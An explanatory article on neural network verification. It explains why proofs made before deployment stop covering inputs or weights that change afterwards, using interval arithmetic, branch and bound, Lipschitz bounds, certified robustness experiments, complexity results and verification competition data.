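# Why offline neural network verification breaks down when inputs or weights change after deployment

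## What a proof made before deployment establishes

A neural network is a function computed in layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical weights that a training procedure has fitted to examples. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematical statements about such functions, for instance that a steering controller never outputs an angle above a certain limit. Engineers mostly use *offline verification*, in which they prove a property of a finished network once, before deploying it. The result is called a *certificate*. After deployment, the inputs or the weights may change. A camera may record weather that was absent from the training images, or a manufacturer may compress the network to fit a cheaper chip. Whether the certificate still applies depends on exactly what the proof established.

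### The property

The networks discussed here are feedforward: the input passes through a fixed sequence of layers and never loops back. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of layer i as

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input x, W_i is a matrix, b_i is a vector of constants and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network (short for rectified linear unit) σ is ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The last layer often omits it. Stacking the layers gives a single function f from input vectors to output vectors. "Weights" will mean all the W_i and b_i together.

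A verification problem adds two sets to the network. The *input set* X holds the inputs for which somebody wants a guarantee, the *output requirement* Y holds the acceptable outputs, and the property is

f(X) ⊆ Y,

that is, every input in X leads to an output in Y. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, takes an example from aviation. A network steers an aircraft clear of intruders by giving each possible manoeuvre a score, and the aircraft follows the manoeuvre with the lowest one. For one of the properties, X contains the situations in which the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the aircraft itself is fast, and Y requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1500. The network should not panic about something slow and far off.

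Researchers have studied *local robustness* more than any other property. A network is locally robust at an input if its decision stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of that input. For an input x₀ with correct label i*, X is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and Y is the set of outputs in which i* scores higher than every other label. A proof of this property covers only the neighbourhood of x₀, so a hundred test images need a hundred separate proofs.

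Both examples fall far short of showing that a network is correct in the ordinary sense. Nobody can write down the set Y for "recognises cats", as Albarghouthi points out, which is why people train networks for such tasks. He argues that choosing the properties is harder than proving them. X is also a set of vectors rather than cats or aircraft, so somebody has to argue separately that the vectors represent the right situations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this problem the embedding gap.

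### Proofs and tests

Testing can check a network on only finitely many inputs, and X normally contains infinitely many points. Even though a computer stores only finitely many numbers, X is still usually far too large to test in full. For example, if each pixel in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit with 256 grey levels can vary by up to a tenth of the full range, each pixel has at least 26 possible values, which makes more than 10^1100 images.

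Testing can refute a property by finding a single *counterexample*, an x in X with f(x) outside Y, but it cannot prove that the property holds unless the tester also knows something about how f behaves between the points tested.

A verifier is a program that takes f, X and Y and returns one of three answers: proved, a counterexample, or unknown. It is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The field treats unsoundness as far worse than incompleteness. In the annual competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. The field is more flexible about completeness because verification can take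 very long, as the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Every problem in the competition has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it has established no more than an incomplete one that returns "unknown".

### Interval arithmetic on a very small network

No computer can run f on every point of X one at a time, but it can run f on a description of the whole set. The simplest way is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number by a range [l, u]. To add two ranges, add their lower ends and add their upper ends. A positive coefficient multiplies both ends, and a negative one also swaps them. ReLU never decreases, so it turns [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. For a whole linear layer y = Wx + b, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule as

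l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b and u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W, W⁻ keeps the negative ones, and zeros fill the gaps. Applied layer by layer, these rules yield a range for each output at a small multiple of the cost of running the network once.

The resulting set is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every reachable output and possibly others. If the over-approximation lies inside Y, then f(X) does too, and the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the check is inconclusive, because that part may contain only unreachable outputs.

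A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show this:

f(x) = a·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with a = 1.

Let X = [−2, 2] and require outputs of at most 3. With a = 1, the function is the absolute value of x, so its largest output on X is 2 and the property holds. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this. Both x and −x lie in [−2, 2], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 2]. Their sum lies in [0, 4], and since 4 exceeds 3, the answer is "unknown".

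An output of 4 would require both neurons to equal 2, so x would have to be 2 and −2 at once. Interval arithmetic tracks each neuron's range but not how the ranges are related. In a simpler example from Albarghouthi, the function x + (−x) equals zero everywhere on [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

In deep networks the excess can grow from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found this when they split verification between two graphics processors, which forced them to use interval bounds in the middle of the network instead of CROWN's tighter ones. On a benchmark network with two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds matched the originals to within a ten-millionth. With four layers they differed by about 4 to 6, and with six layers by more than 700. All of these bounds were still sound. CROWN's bounds are tighter because it expresses them as linear functions of the original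 input, which preserves the dependence between neurons that intervals lose.

### Branch and bound

The other remedy is to cut the problem into smaller cases. For the small network, one cut at zero suffices:

| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 0] | [0, 2] |

Each half gives [0, 2], which satisfies the requirement, and the two halves together make up X. That proves the property.

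Cutting X at zero works so well because ReLU bends there. If the range entering a ReLU does not cross zero, the ReLU is linear on that range, and either returns every input unchanged or always returns zero. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) calls such a neuron stable. On each half of X both neurons are stable and one of them contributes nothing, so the interval calculation loses no connection between them.

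*Branch and bound* automates the procedure. In the version described in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021), the verifier keeps a list of pieces that at first contains only X. It takes a piece from the list and computes an over-approximation of the outputs. If the over-approximation lies inside Y, the verifier sets the piece aside as finished. If the piece violates the requirement, the verifier stops. Otherwise it cuts the piece in two and puts both parts back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds, and the finished pieces are a record of the proof. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods are special cases of this scheme. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines it with linear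 bounds computed on graphics processors.

A verifier can also split on a neuron instead of the input, with one case assuming that the number entering a certain ReLU is at least zero and the other that it is negative. This usually works better for images, which have hundreds or thousands of input numbers. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network with four ReLUs whose output o must satisfy o + 14 ≥ 0. The initial lower bound on o + 14 is −7, which is too low to prove the property. After four splits and nine bound computations in total, five cases remain and all of them pass. Splitting every ReLU would have produced 2⁴ = 16 cases, and a network with a thousand ReLUs would have 2^1000, which is why much of the research goes into choosing which neuron to split next.

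Once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear there, and a bounding method that handles linear functions exactly can decide the case. This is why the procedure of Ugare and colleagues is complete. Plain interval arithmetic is not exact for linear functions, and splitting the input into smaller pieces does not make it exact. Suppose the requirement is x + (−x) ≤ 0 on [0, 1]. On a piece [l, u], interval arithmetic gives the upper bound u − l, which is above zero whenever the piece has positive width, so the splitting never ends even though the property is true.

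### Margin and Lipschitz constant

That last example fails because there is no room between the true output and the limit. The *margin* of a proof is the distance between the worst output the proof allows and the limit. For the small network, the proof allows outputs up to 2 and the limit is 3, so the margin is 1. The margin depends on the proof as well as the network. If the limit were 5, interval arithmetic without any cut would prove the property with margin 1, while the proof with the cut would have margin 3.

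A *Lipschitz constant* bounds how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. It is a number L such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| for all x and x′, with norms in place of absolute values when there are several inputs or outputs. The small network has slope −1 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so L = 1.

A known Lipschitz constant can turn tests into a proof. The network outputs 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. Every point of X lies within distance 1 of one of these inputs, so with L = 1 no output can exceed 1 + 1 = 2. The two tests therefore prove the property with the same margin as before. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, build a verifier on Lipschitz continuity, though with a more elaborate search for the extreme outputs. A loose constant weakens the argument just as a loose interval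 does. If we knew only that L = 3, the two tests would give a bound of 1 + 3 = 4, which is too high to prove the property.

### What the certificate depends on

In the hand calculation, the endpoints −2 and 2 come from the input set. The weights are the coefficients 1 and −1 in front of x, and a and 1 in front of the two neurons. The limit 3 is the output requirement. Changing any of these values creates a different problem, which needs its own argument even if the answer turns out to be the same.

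The calculation also assumed exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiers often treat networks as real-valued anyway. The paper presents a new version of the standard language for verification problems, partly to let users declare which type of number they mean, which the first version did not allow. Each problem in this language comes with a separate file containing the network, usually in the ONNX format. ONNX has no formal semantics yet, meaning that no document defines mathematically which function a given file computes. The paper therefore calls for every verification task to record the ONNX version. A related problem arose in the 2025 competition, where some tools submitted counterexamples whose stated output was missing or differed from what the reference software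 computed for the same input. The organisers decided to rely on the reference software alone.

The certificate for the small network proves that if a = 1 and the other weights are as given, the output in exact arithmetic is at most 3 for every real x in [−2, 2].

### Inputs and weights that change with time

Wei and Liu attach a time t to each part of the problem: X(t) is the input set at time t, f^t the network and Y(t) the output requirement. A proof completed at time t₀ establishes

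f^{t₀}(X(t₀)) ⊆ Y(t₀),

and what the user of the system needs at a later time t is

f^t(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t).

*Domain shift* is a change over time in the inputs the network receives. In its pure form, X(t) changes while the network and the output requirement stay fixed. For example, when a vision system processes a video, each frame is a new image around which to check robustness. Wei and Liu measure a shift as the largest distance from any point in the new set to its nearest point in the old set. If the small network's input set moves from [−2, 2] to [−1, 3], the shift is 1, because the farthest new input, 3, is 1 away from the old set. If the set shrinks to [−1, 1], the shift is zero.

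A *network update* is any change to the weights after verification. In its pure form, X and Y stay fixed. Wei and Liu mention a network that predicts vehicle paths and adapts to individual drivers. Ugare and colleagues add changes that don't come from learning after deployment, such as quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) and pruning (removing some of them). The size of an update is a list that gives, for each layer, the norm of the difference between the old and new weight matrices. Raising a from 1 to 1.5 in the small network changes the last layer by 0.5 and leaves the first unchanged. A robot that keeps learning after moving to a new building undergoes domain shift and network updates together, and if the new building has a lower speed limit, Y(t) changes as well.

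## How changing inputs escape the certificate

A delivery robot that starts work in June meets little darkness, but by December it works in the dark for hours every day. If the engineers included the dark scenes in the input set X, its certificate still applies in December. Otherwise, the certificate never covered those scenes, including the few the robot met in June.

### How often an input occurs

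The *input distribution* is how often each input occurs in operation, which the input set X does not record. The property f(X) ⊆ Y requires f(x) to lie in Y for every x in X, so a proof of it holds however often each x occurs, if at all. Take the small network with f(x) = |x|, whose outputs on [−2, 2] never exceed 2. If its inputs lie mostly near 0 one month and mostly near 2 the next, the average output rises from about 0 to about 2, but no output exceeds 2 in either month. The distance that Wei and Liu use to measure a shift also stays at zero, because it compares only the old and new input sets.

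An error rate is an average over the input distribution, so it can change when only the frequencies do. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If 95% of the images come from daytime, the overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

If day and night images become equally common, it is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

The error rate has risen more than fivefold, although the network performs exactly as before on each type of image and no new type has appeared. The 1.95% measured in June was correct for that month's mix of images.

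Inputs of a new type can also raise the error rate, so a statistical guarantee can fail in both cases, while a worst-case certificate stops applying only when inputs leave X. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that a standard statistical method calibrated on clean photographs failed on corrupted ones, which are inputs of a new type.

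*Certified accuracy*, a common figure in verification research, mixes the two kinds of guarantee. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Each proof covers the worst case in one neighbourhood, but the percentage describes a sample of images and may differ for another sample. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how well the figure carries over to other images. They trained ten networks to classify handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Le and Cao ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image, and compared the network's score on the first 50 with its score on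 the other 50.

For the digits, the two scores had a correlation above 96%, so networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. For the Martian images, the correlation fell as low as 31%. Some of that gap may arise because the Martian networks differed much less from each other, which tends to lower a correlation, and because ten networks is a small sample. Still, the score on one half of the Martian images was an unreliable guide to the score on the other even without any shift, since both halves came from the same dataset.

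### When the input set grows

The small network shows what happens when inputs leave X. Its certificate proves that outputs stay at or below the required limit of 3 for inputs in [−2, 2], with a margin of 1. Suppose the input set grows to [−2, b], where b is greater than 2.

The farthest new input, b, is b − 2 away from the old set. Since the proof allows outputs of at most 2 on the old set and the Lipschitz constant L is 1, no output on the enlarged set can exceed

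2 + 1 × (b − 2) = b,

which stays within the limit as long as b ≤ 3. The same reasoning works for any network with a single output and an upper limit: a proof with margin m and a Lipschitz constant L together cover new inputs up to a distance of m/L from X. The constant has to hold on the enlarged set, though. A constant that somebody computed for X alone gives no information about how steep the function is outside X.

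At b = 3.5 the requirement fails, because f(3.5) = 3.5. In this example, the Lipschitz bound happens to stop guaranteeing the requirement exactly where the requirement starts to fail. With a looser constant, it would stop earlier. If we knew only that L = 3, the bound would be 2 + 3 × (b − 2), which passes the limit once b exceeds about 2.33.

| b | Largest true output | Bound with L = 1 | Bound with L = 3 |
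|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

With b = 2.5 and L = 3, the requirement is still true but no longer proved. With b = 3.5, it is false. A bound above 3 is consistent with either case, so only a counterexample, such as x = 3.5, shows that the requirement has become false.

An "unknown" result calls for more computing time, while a violation, according to Wei and Liu, requires engineers to stop the process and repair the network. The enlarged set has no guarantee until one of these steps leads to a new proof. When people say that a shift "breaks" a certificate, they usually mean only that this proof is missing, since the certificate for [−2, 2] still holds.

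### A new image outside every neighbourhood

Suppose a verifier has proved an image classifier locally robust around each of 10,000 test images with ε = 2/255, so each proof covers changes of up to two levels in every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. A new camera image is covered only if all its colour values lie within two levels of the corresponding values in a single test image. A photograph of a street that nobody has photographed before practically never meets this condition. Brightening every pixel by three levels takes even a test image outside the range its own proof covers.

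Wei and Liu give the example of an object detector that processes video. The video may contain images outside the finite training set, and proofs around the training images don't establish whether the detector is robust on those images.

A Lipschitz constant would extend the proofs somewhat, as it did for the small network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the distance for classifiers. Let F₁(x) be the highest score at an image x, F₂(x) the second highest, and L a Lipschitz constant for the vector of scores. If we measure distance in the ordinary Euclidean way, the decision cannot change within

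r(x) = (F₁(x) − F₂(x)) / (√2 · L).

The gap between the two scores serves as the margin. The formula includes the factor √2 because one change to the image can lower the highest score and raise its rival at the same time. With scores of 5 and 2 and L = 1, the radius is about 2.1. A simple way to find L is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the result is usually far too large. With L = 100, the radius shrinks to about 0.02. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend building networks with a small known constant from the start. Running such a network once on a new image also gives a radius there, but this is a new certificate that does not depend on the proofs around the test images.

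Enlarging the certified neighbourhood to cover more inputs sharply lowers accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compares methods of *certified training*, which fit a network so that a verifier can later prove its robustness. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best network at ε = 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 64.4% and classified 78.8% of the unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, the best figures were 35.4% and 54.3%. Ordinary training, which does not aim for provable robustness, reached 91.3% on the unaltered images.

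A very large neighbourhood would also be the wrong set. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, observe that a neighbourhood wide enough to contain a night-time version of an image also contains pictures that no camera could produce. A network might fail on those pictures and still work perfectly well at night.

A decision can be wrong even where a local robustness proof applies. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that a network which is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. In an extreme case, a network that labels every image "clear road" is locally robust at every image and every distance. Researchers can guard against this on a test set by counting only the correct decisions, but nobody supplies the right labels in operation. If fog makes a classifier mistake a lorry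 for the sky, a robustness proof at that image would establish only that slightly different fog leads to the same mistake.

### Certified networks in fog, blur and darkness

Several groups have measured how certified networks behave under this kind of change. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra et al., 2021), an early experiment, used randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. A clearer majority gives a larger radius around the image within which the answer cannot change. Because the method estimates the majority from a sample, the radius holds with a chosen statistical confidence, here 99.9%.

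Sun and colleagues computed certified radii for networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, using altered versions of the test images. The alterations imitate effects such as fog, changing daylight and camera motion blur, and came from a widely used family of benchmarks introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). The averages below count a wrong answer as a radius of zero.

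| Test images | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 |
| Changed brightness | 0.439 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 |
| Fog | 0.187 |
| Changed contrast | 0.137 |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average radius fell from 0.600 on unaltered images to 0.256 across all fifteen alterations. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the noise used in training, which prepares a network for fine-grained changes but not for changes spread over large areas, such as fog. When they added such changes to the training images and adjusted the training objective, the radius in fog rose to 0.275, still about half the same network's radius on unaltered images.

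Sun and colleagues computed new radii at each altered image, so these numbers do not contradict the old radii around the unaltered images. Those old radii were also small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so brightening all of them by about two levels out of 255 moves the image a distance of 0.461. The experiment shows that a good average radius on familiar images is a poor predictor of the radius in fog. The drop occurred partly because some answers became wrong and partly because others stayed right with a smaller radius.

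Mao and colleagues studied networks with deterministic proofs, which involve no sampling. They trained the networks on handwritten digits and tested them on fifteen kinds of alteration absent from training. Certified training preserved accuracy better than ordinary training on most alterations, but it failed on changed brightness. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not reliably the most accurate on altered images. The experiment measured only how often the networks were right, so it does not show what a verifier could still prove.

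A proof covers fog itself only if X contains foggy images, which a second network can generate. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark of this type, in which a generative network slants an image of a digit according to a short list of numbers. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and lets those numbers vary within a small ball. The proof covers every slanted digit the generator can produce from that ball, however much its pixels differ from the original's.

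Ghalan and colleagues took their altered images from a driving simulator instead. They trained four small networks to steer a car by camera, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. One network for each road learned from clear conditions only, and the other from clear weather, fog, night and low sun. At regular points along the road they captured a clear image and an altered image from exactly the same position, and blended them:

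x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_altered − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A single number s describes the strength of the fog or darkness, so the verifier has to bound the steering over an interval of s rather than over thousands of independent pixels. Ghalan and colleagues cut that interval into 16 pieces at each position and bounded each piece with CROWN. With only four pieces, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the permitted limit, which alone would not have shown whether the limit could be exceeded.

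The property limited how far the network's steering could deviate, on average along the road, from its steering on the clear images. Ghalan and colleagues based the limit on the lane's width. The car had 0.668 metres of room on each side, and they calculated the constant steering error that would use up that room in 1.85 seconds at 20 miles per hour. They then compared the proofs with three simulated laps for each case.

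| Training | Condition | Highway: laps | Highway: proof | Arterial: laps | Arterial: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | stayed in lane | yes | left lane | no |
| Clear only | Night | left lane | no | left lane | no |
| Clear only | Low sun | left lane | no | left lane | no |
| All four | Fog | stayed in lane | yes | stayed in lane | no |
| All four | Night | stayed in lane | yes | stayed in lane | no |
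| All four | Low sun | stayed in lane | yes | stayed in lane | yes |

The proofs and the laps agree in ten of the twelve cases. The six highway cases deserve less weight because Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds by looking at highway laps, although the verdicts there hold for a fairly wide range of values. They used the same figure for the arterial road, where four of the six cases agree. In the most encouraging result, shown in the first row, a network trained without fog received a certificate for foggy highway images, and the laps supported it.

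The two disagreements come from the choice of input set. The verifier allowed the strength s to differ at each of the 133 positions on the arterial road. For the network trained on all four conditions, Ghalan and colleagues found combinations of strengths, in fog and at night, that pushed the average deviation to about 1.2 times the limit. The property is false for that input set, so even a better verifier could not have proved it. But the simulator applies one strength to the whole road, and no single strength pushed this network's average deviation past the limit.

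The arterial network trained only on clear images had its worst results between the tested conditions. In fog, its average deviation was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times at s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. The network would have passed a check at full strength alone in both cases. Ghalan and colleagues think these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane. That explanation is incomplete because the laps took place at full strength, where the average deviation was within the limit. They have not yet driven the intermediate conditions, and they call the evidence for failures between the test cases preliminary.

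The intermediate images are also blends of two pictures, and a half-and-half blend may not look like fog of half the density. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but they dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

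## Why one proof cannot cover every future input

Engineers who expect the inputs to change could try to put every future input into X before deployment. The proof would be harder, but they would need it only once. Wei and Liu state what it would have to establish:

f^{t′}(⋃ₜ X(t)) ⊆ ⋂ₜ Y(t) for every time t′.

The union on the left contains every input that may arrive at any time. The intersection on the right contains only the outputs acceptable at all times. Every version f^{t′} of the network must map the first set into the second. If the weights never change, f is the only version.

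A network that meets this condition is safe at all times, because any input x that arrives at time t belongs to the union, so f^t(x) lies in the intersection and therefore in Y(t). However, the condition is stricter than safety requires. Suppose the small network f(x) = |x| receives inputs in [−1, 1] in June, when its outputs may not exceed 1, and inputs in [−2, 2] in December, when the limit is 2. The network is safe in both months. But the union of the input sets is [−2, 2] and the intersection of the output sets only allows outputs up to 1, so f(2) = 2 violates the condition. Wei and Liu call the condition conservative and often intractable, and propose proving f^t(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t) again at each time instead.

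For some tasks, no network can meet the condition. Suppose a driving network outputs a braking force between 0 and 1. The force must be at least 0.8 in front of an obstacle and at most 0.1 on a clear road. No number satisfies both requirements, so the intersection is empty, and even a network that drives perfectly fails the condition.

### Requirements that depend on the input

The contradiction disappears if each input has its own set of permitted outputs. If Y_x is the set of outputs permitted at input x, the property becomes

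f(x) ∈ Y_x for every x in X.

In practice, engineers divide X into regions X₁, …, X_k, give each region its own output requirement Y_i, and prove f(X_i) ⊆ Y_i for each i. For the driving network, they need one proof for images with an obstacle and another for images of a clear road.

This works only if the input determines which outputs are acceptable. A camera blinded by low sun may record the same white image whether or not there is an obstacle ahead, and no single braking force suits both situations. If a robot's speed limit differs between buildings, the network needs the limit as an extra input.

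The permitted outputs can also vary continuously with the input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a network controls an aircraft on a taxiway. The network's output has to stay within a band of fixed width around a linear function of the inputs, which include the aircraft's position and heading. The standard language for verification problems could not express a limit that moves with the input, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copy the inputs into the output.

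A taxiing aircraft's position is a number, so an inequality can describe a region of positions. Nobody can write a similar formula for "all images containing a pedestrian". Using only the pixel values, it would have to include an image of a child half hidden by a parked car and exclude an image of a poster showing the same child. A program that sorted every possible image correctly would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the engineers could use it instead of the network. A second learned detector could sort the images, but its mistakes would then carry over into the proof.

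### Counting neighbourhoods

Engineers could avoid the formula by collecting labelled images and proving local robustness around each one until the neighbourhoods covered every input.

Take grey images of 784 pixels, with each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and neighbourhoods that allow each pixel to change by 2/256. Each neighbourhood spans 4/256 = 1/64 of the range of each pixel, so covering one pixel's range takes 64 of them. Covering the whole space takes

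64^784 ≈ 10^1416.

Covering every possible CIFAR-10 image, each made up of 3,072 numbers, would take more than 10^5548 proofs. A billion computers, each completing a billion proofs per second since the Big Bang, would have finished fewer than 10^36.

Almost all of these neighbourhoods contain only noise and don't need a proof. But to exclude them, the engineers would need a description of the realistic images, which they lacked in the first place.

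The count rules out checking the neighbourhoods one at a time. It does not rule out a symbolic proof, which reasons about all the points of a set together. The proof for the small network covered infinitely many inputs with two cases. A symbolic proof can even cover every possible image. Let g be any network with a single output, and add a few operations at the end:

f(x) = 3 − ReLU(3 − g(x)).

Since ReLU never returns a negative number, f(x) is at most 3 for every x. When g(x) is at most 3, f(x) equals g(x), and otherwise f(x) is 3. An engineer can limit a steering angle this way for every image, past or future. The proof takes one line, whatever the size of g and the number of pixels, because the limit does not depend on what the image shows. No similarly short proof is known for a requirement to steer around pedestrians.

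### How hard the problem can get

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For verification, researchers usually consider *reachability*, the problem of deciding whether a network f maps any input in a set X to an output in a set B. If B contains all the outputs that violate a safety requirement, the network meets the requirement on X exactly when B is unreachable from X.

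Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a way to solve any NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

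In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the claim but found gaps in the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the input x as the evidence. Anyone can check x by running the network on it, but x consists of real numbers, and they had not shown that a short x always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list stating whether each ReLU is active (passes its input on) or inactive (returns zero). Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, so finding a suitable x is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In a longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they also showed that a short x exists whenever B is reachable.

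The other half of the proof shows that reachability is at least as hard as 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not C" as 1 − C, and "P or Q or R" as

1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q − R).

For the clause "A or B or not C", this simplifies to 1 − ReLU(C − A − B). The result is 0 when C is true and A and B are false, which is the only case where the clause is false, and 1 otherwise. The network then sums the results for all m clauses. The sum is m exactly when every clause is true.

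The inputs are real numbers, however, so the network also has to detect values between 0 and 1. For this, Sälzer and Lange give each input x an additional output

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The version by Katz and colleagues also accepted some values in between, which was another of the gaps. With this correction, a verifier that always decided reachability quickly would also solve 3SAT quickly. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built on the same idea, with 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none. Because the designers know the right answers in advance, they can use it to catch verifiers that make mistakes.

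Verification is computationally hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). These results apply to fixed weights, and uncertain weights are a separate question.

Safety is the opposite of reachability, so proving safety is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is false, but no known method always gives a short proof that a property is true, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. A branch-and-bound record can be very long because it lists every case. Under the competition's rules, a tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, but a tool that reports a property as proved supplies no evidence. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers hope eventually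 to require proofs too.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a companion paper to *Reluplex*, notes that a naive solver may have to check a linear problem for each combination. The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of this work by first solving the linear part of the problem without the ReLUs, then returning to individual ReLUs only where it has to.

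NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. It also does not explain why small input sets are easier than large ones in practice. The 3SAT construction uses inputs between 0 and 1, but multiplying the first layer's weights by 1,000 produces the same problem for inputs between 0 and 0.001, so hard cases exist for neighbourhoods of any size. For a given network, the size of the input set X matters because it affects how many ReLUs the verifier has to split.

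### Why larger sets give looser bounds

Enlarging X widens the range of numbers entering each ReLU, so more of these ranges cross zero and fewer ReLUs are stable. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN replaces the bent function by two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the range is [l, u], with l negative and u positive, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the upper line as

u(v − l)/(u − l).

When a neuron's input v ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the line joining the ReLU's values at l and u is farthest above the ReLU at v = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). For example, a neuron might receive the value 1 at the centre of X and values between 1 − r and 1 + r elsewhere in X.

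| r | Range entering the ReLU | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.5, 1.5] | 0 |
| 2 | [−1, 3] | 0.75 |
| 4 | [−3, 5] | 1.88 |
| 8 | [−7, 9] | 3.94 |

The verifier makes no error at this neuron up to r = 1. Beyond that, the gap grows and widens the ranges in the next layer, where more neurons may become unstable.

Cutting X into pieces narrows the ranges again, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input produces 2^5 = 32 pieces for five inputs and about 10^236 for 784. Verifiers for image networks therefore split on neurons instead, and the number of possible cases then depends on the number of unstable neurons.

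### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In the 2026 competition, thirteen tools attempted up to 3,618 problems on rented computers of equal cost. The rules allow six hours in total for each benchmark, although two benchmarks list longer times. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which came first again.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
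| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Collins (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 min on average | 62 of 62 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | about 30 s on average | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

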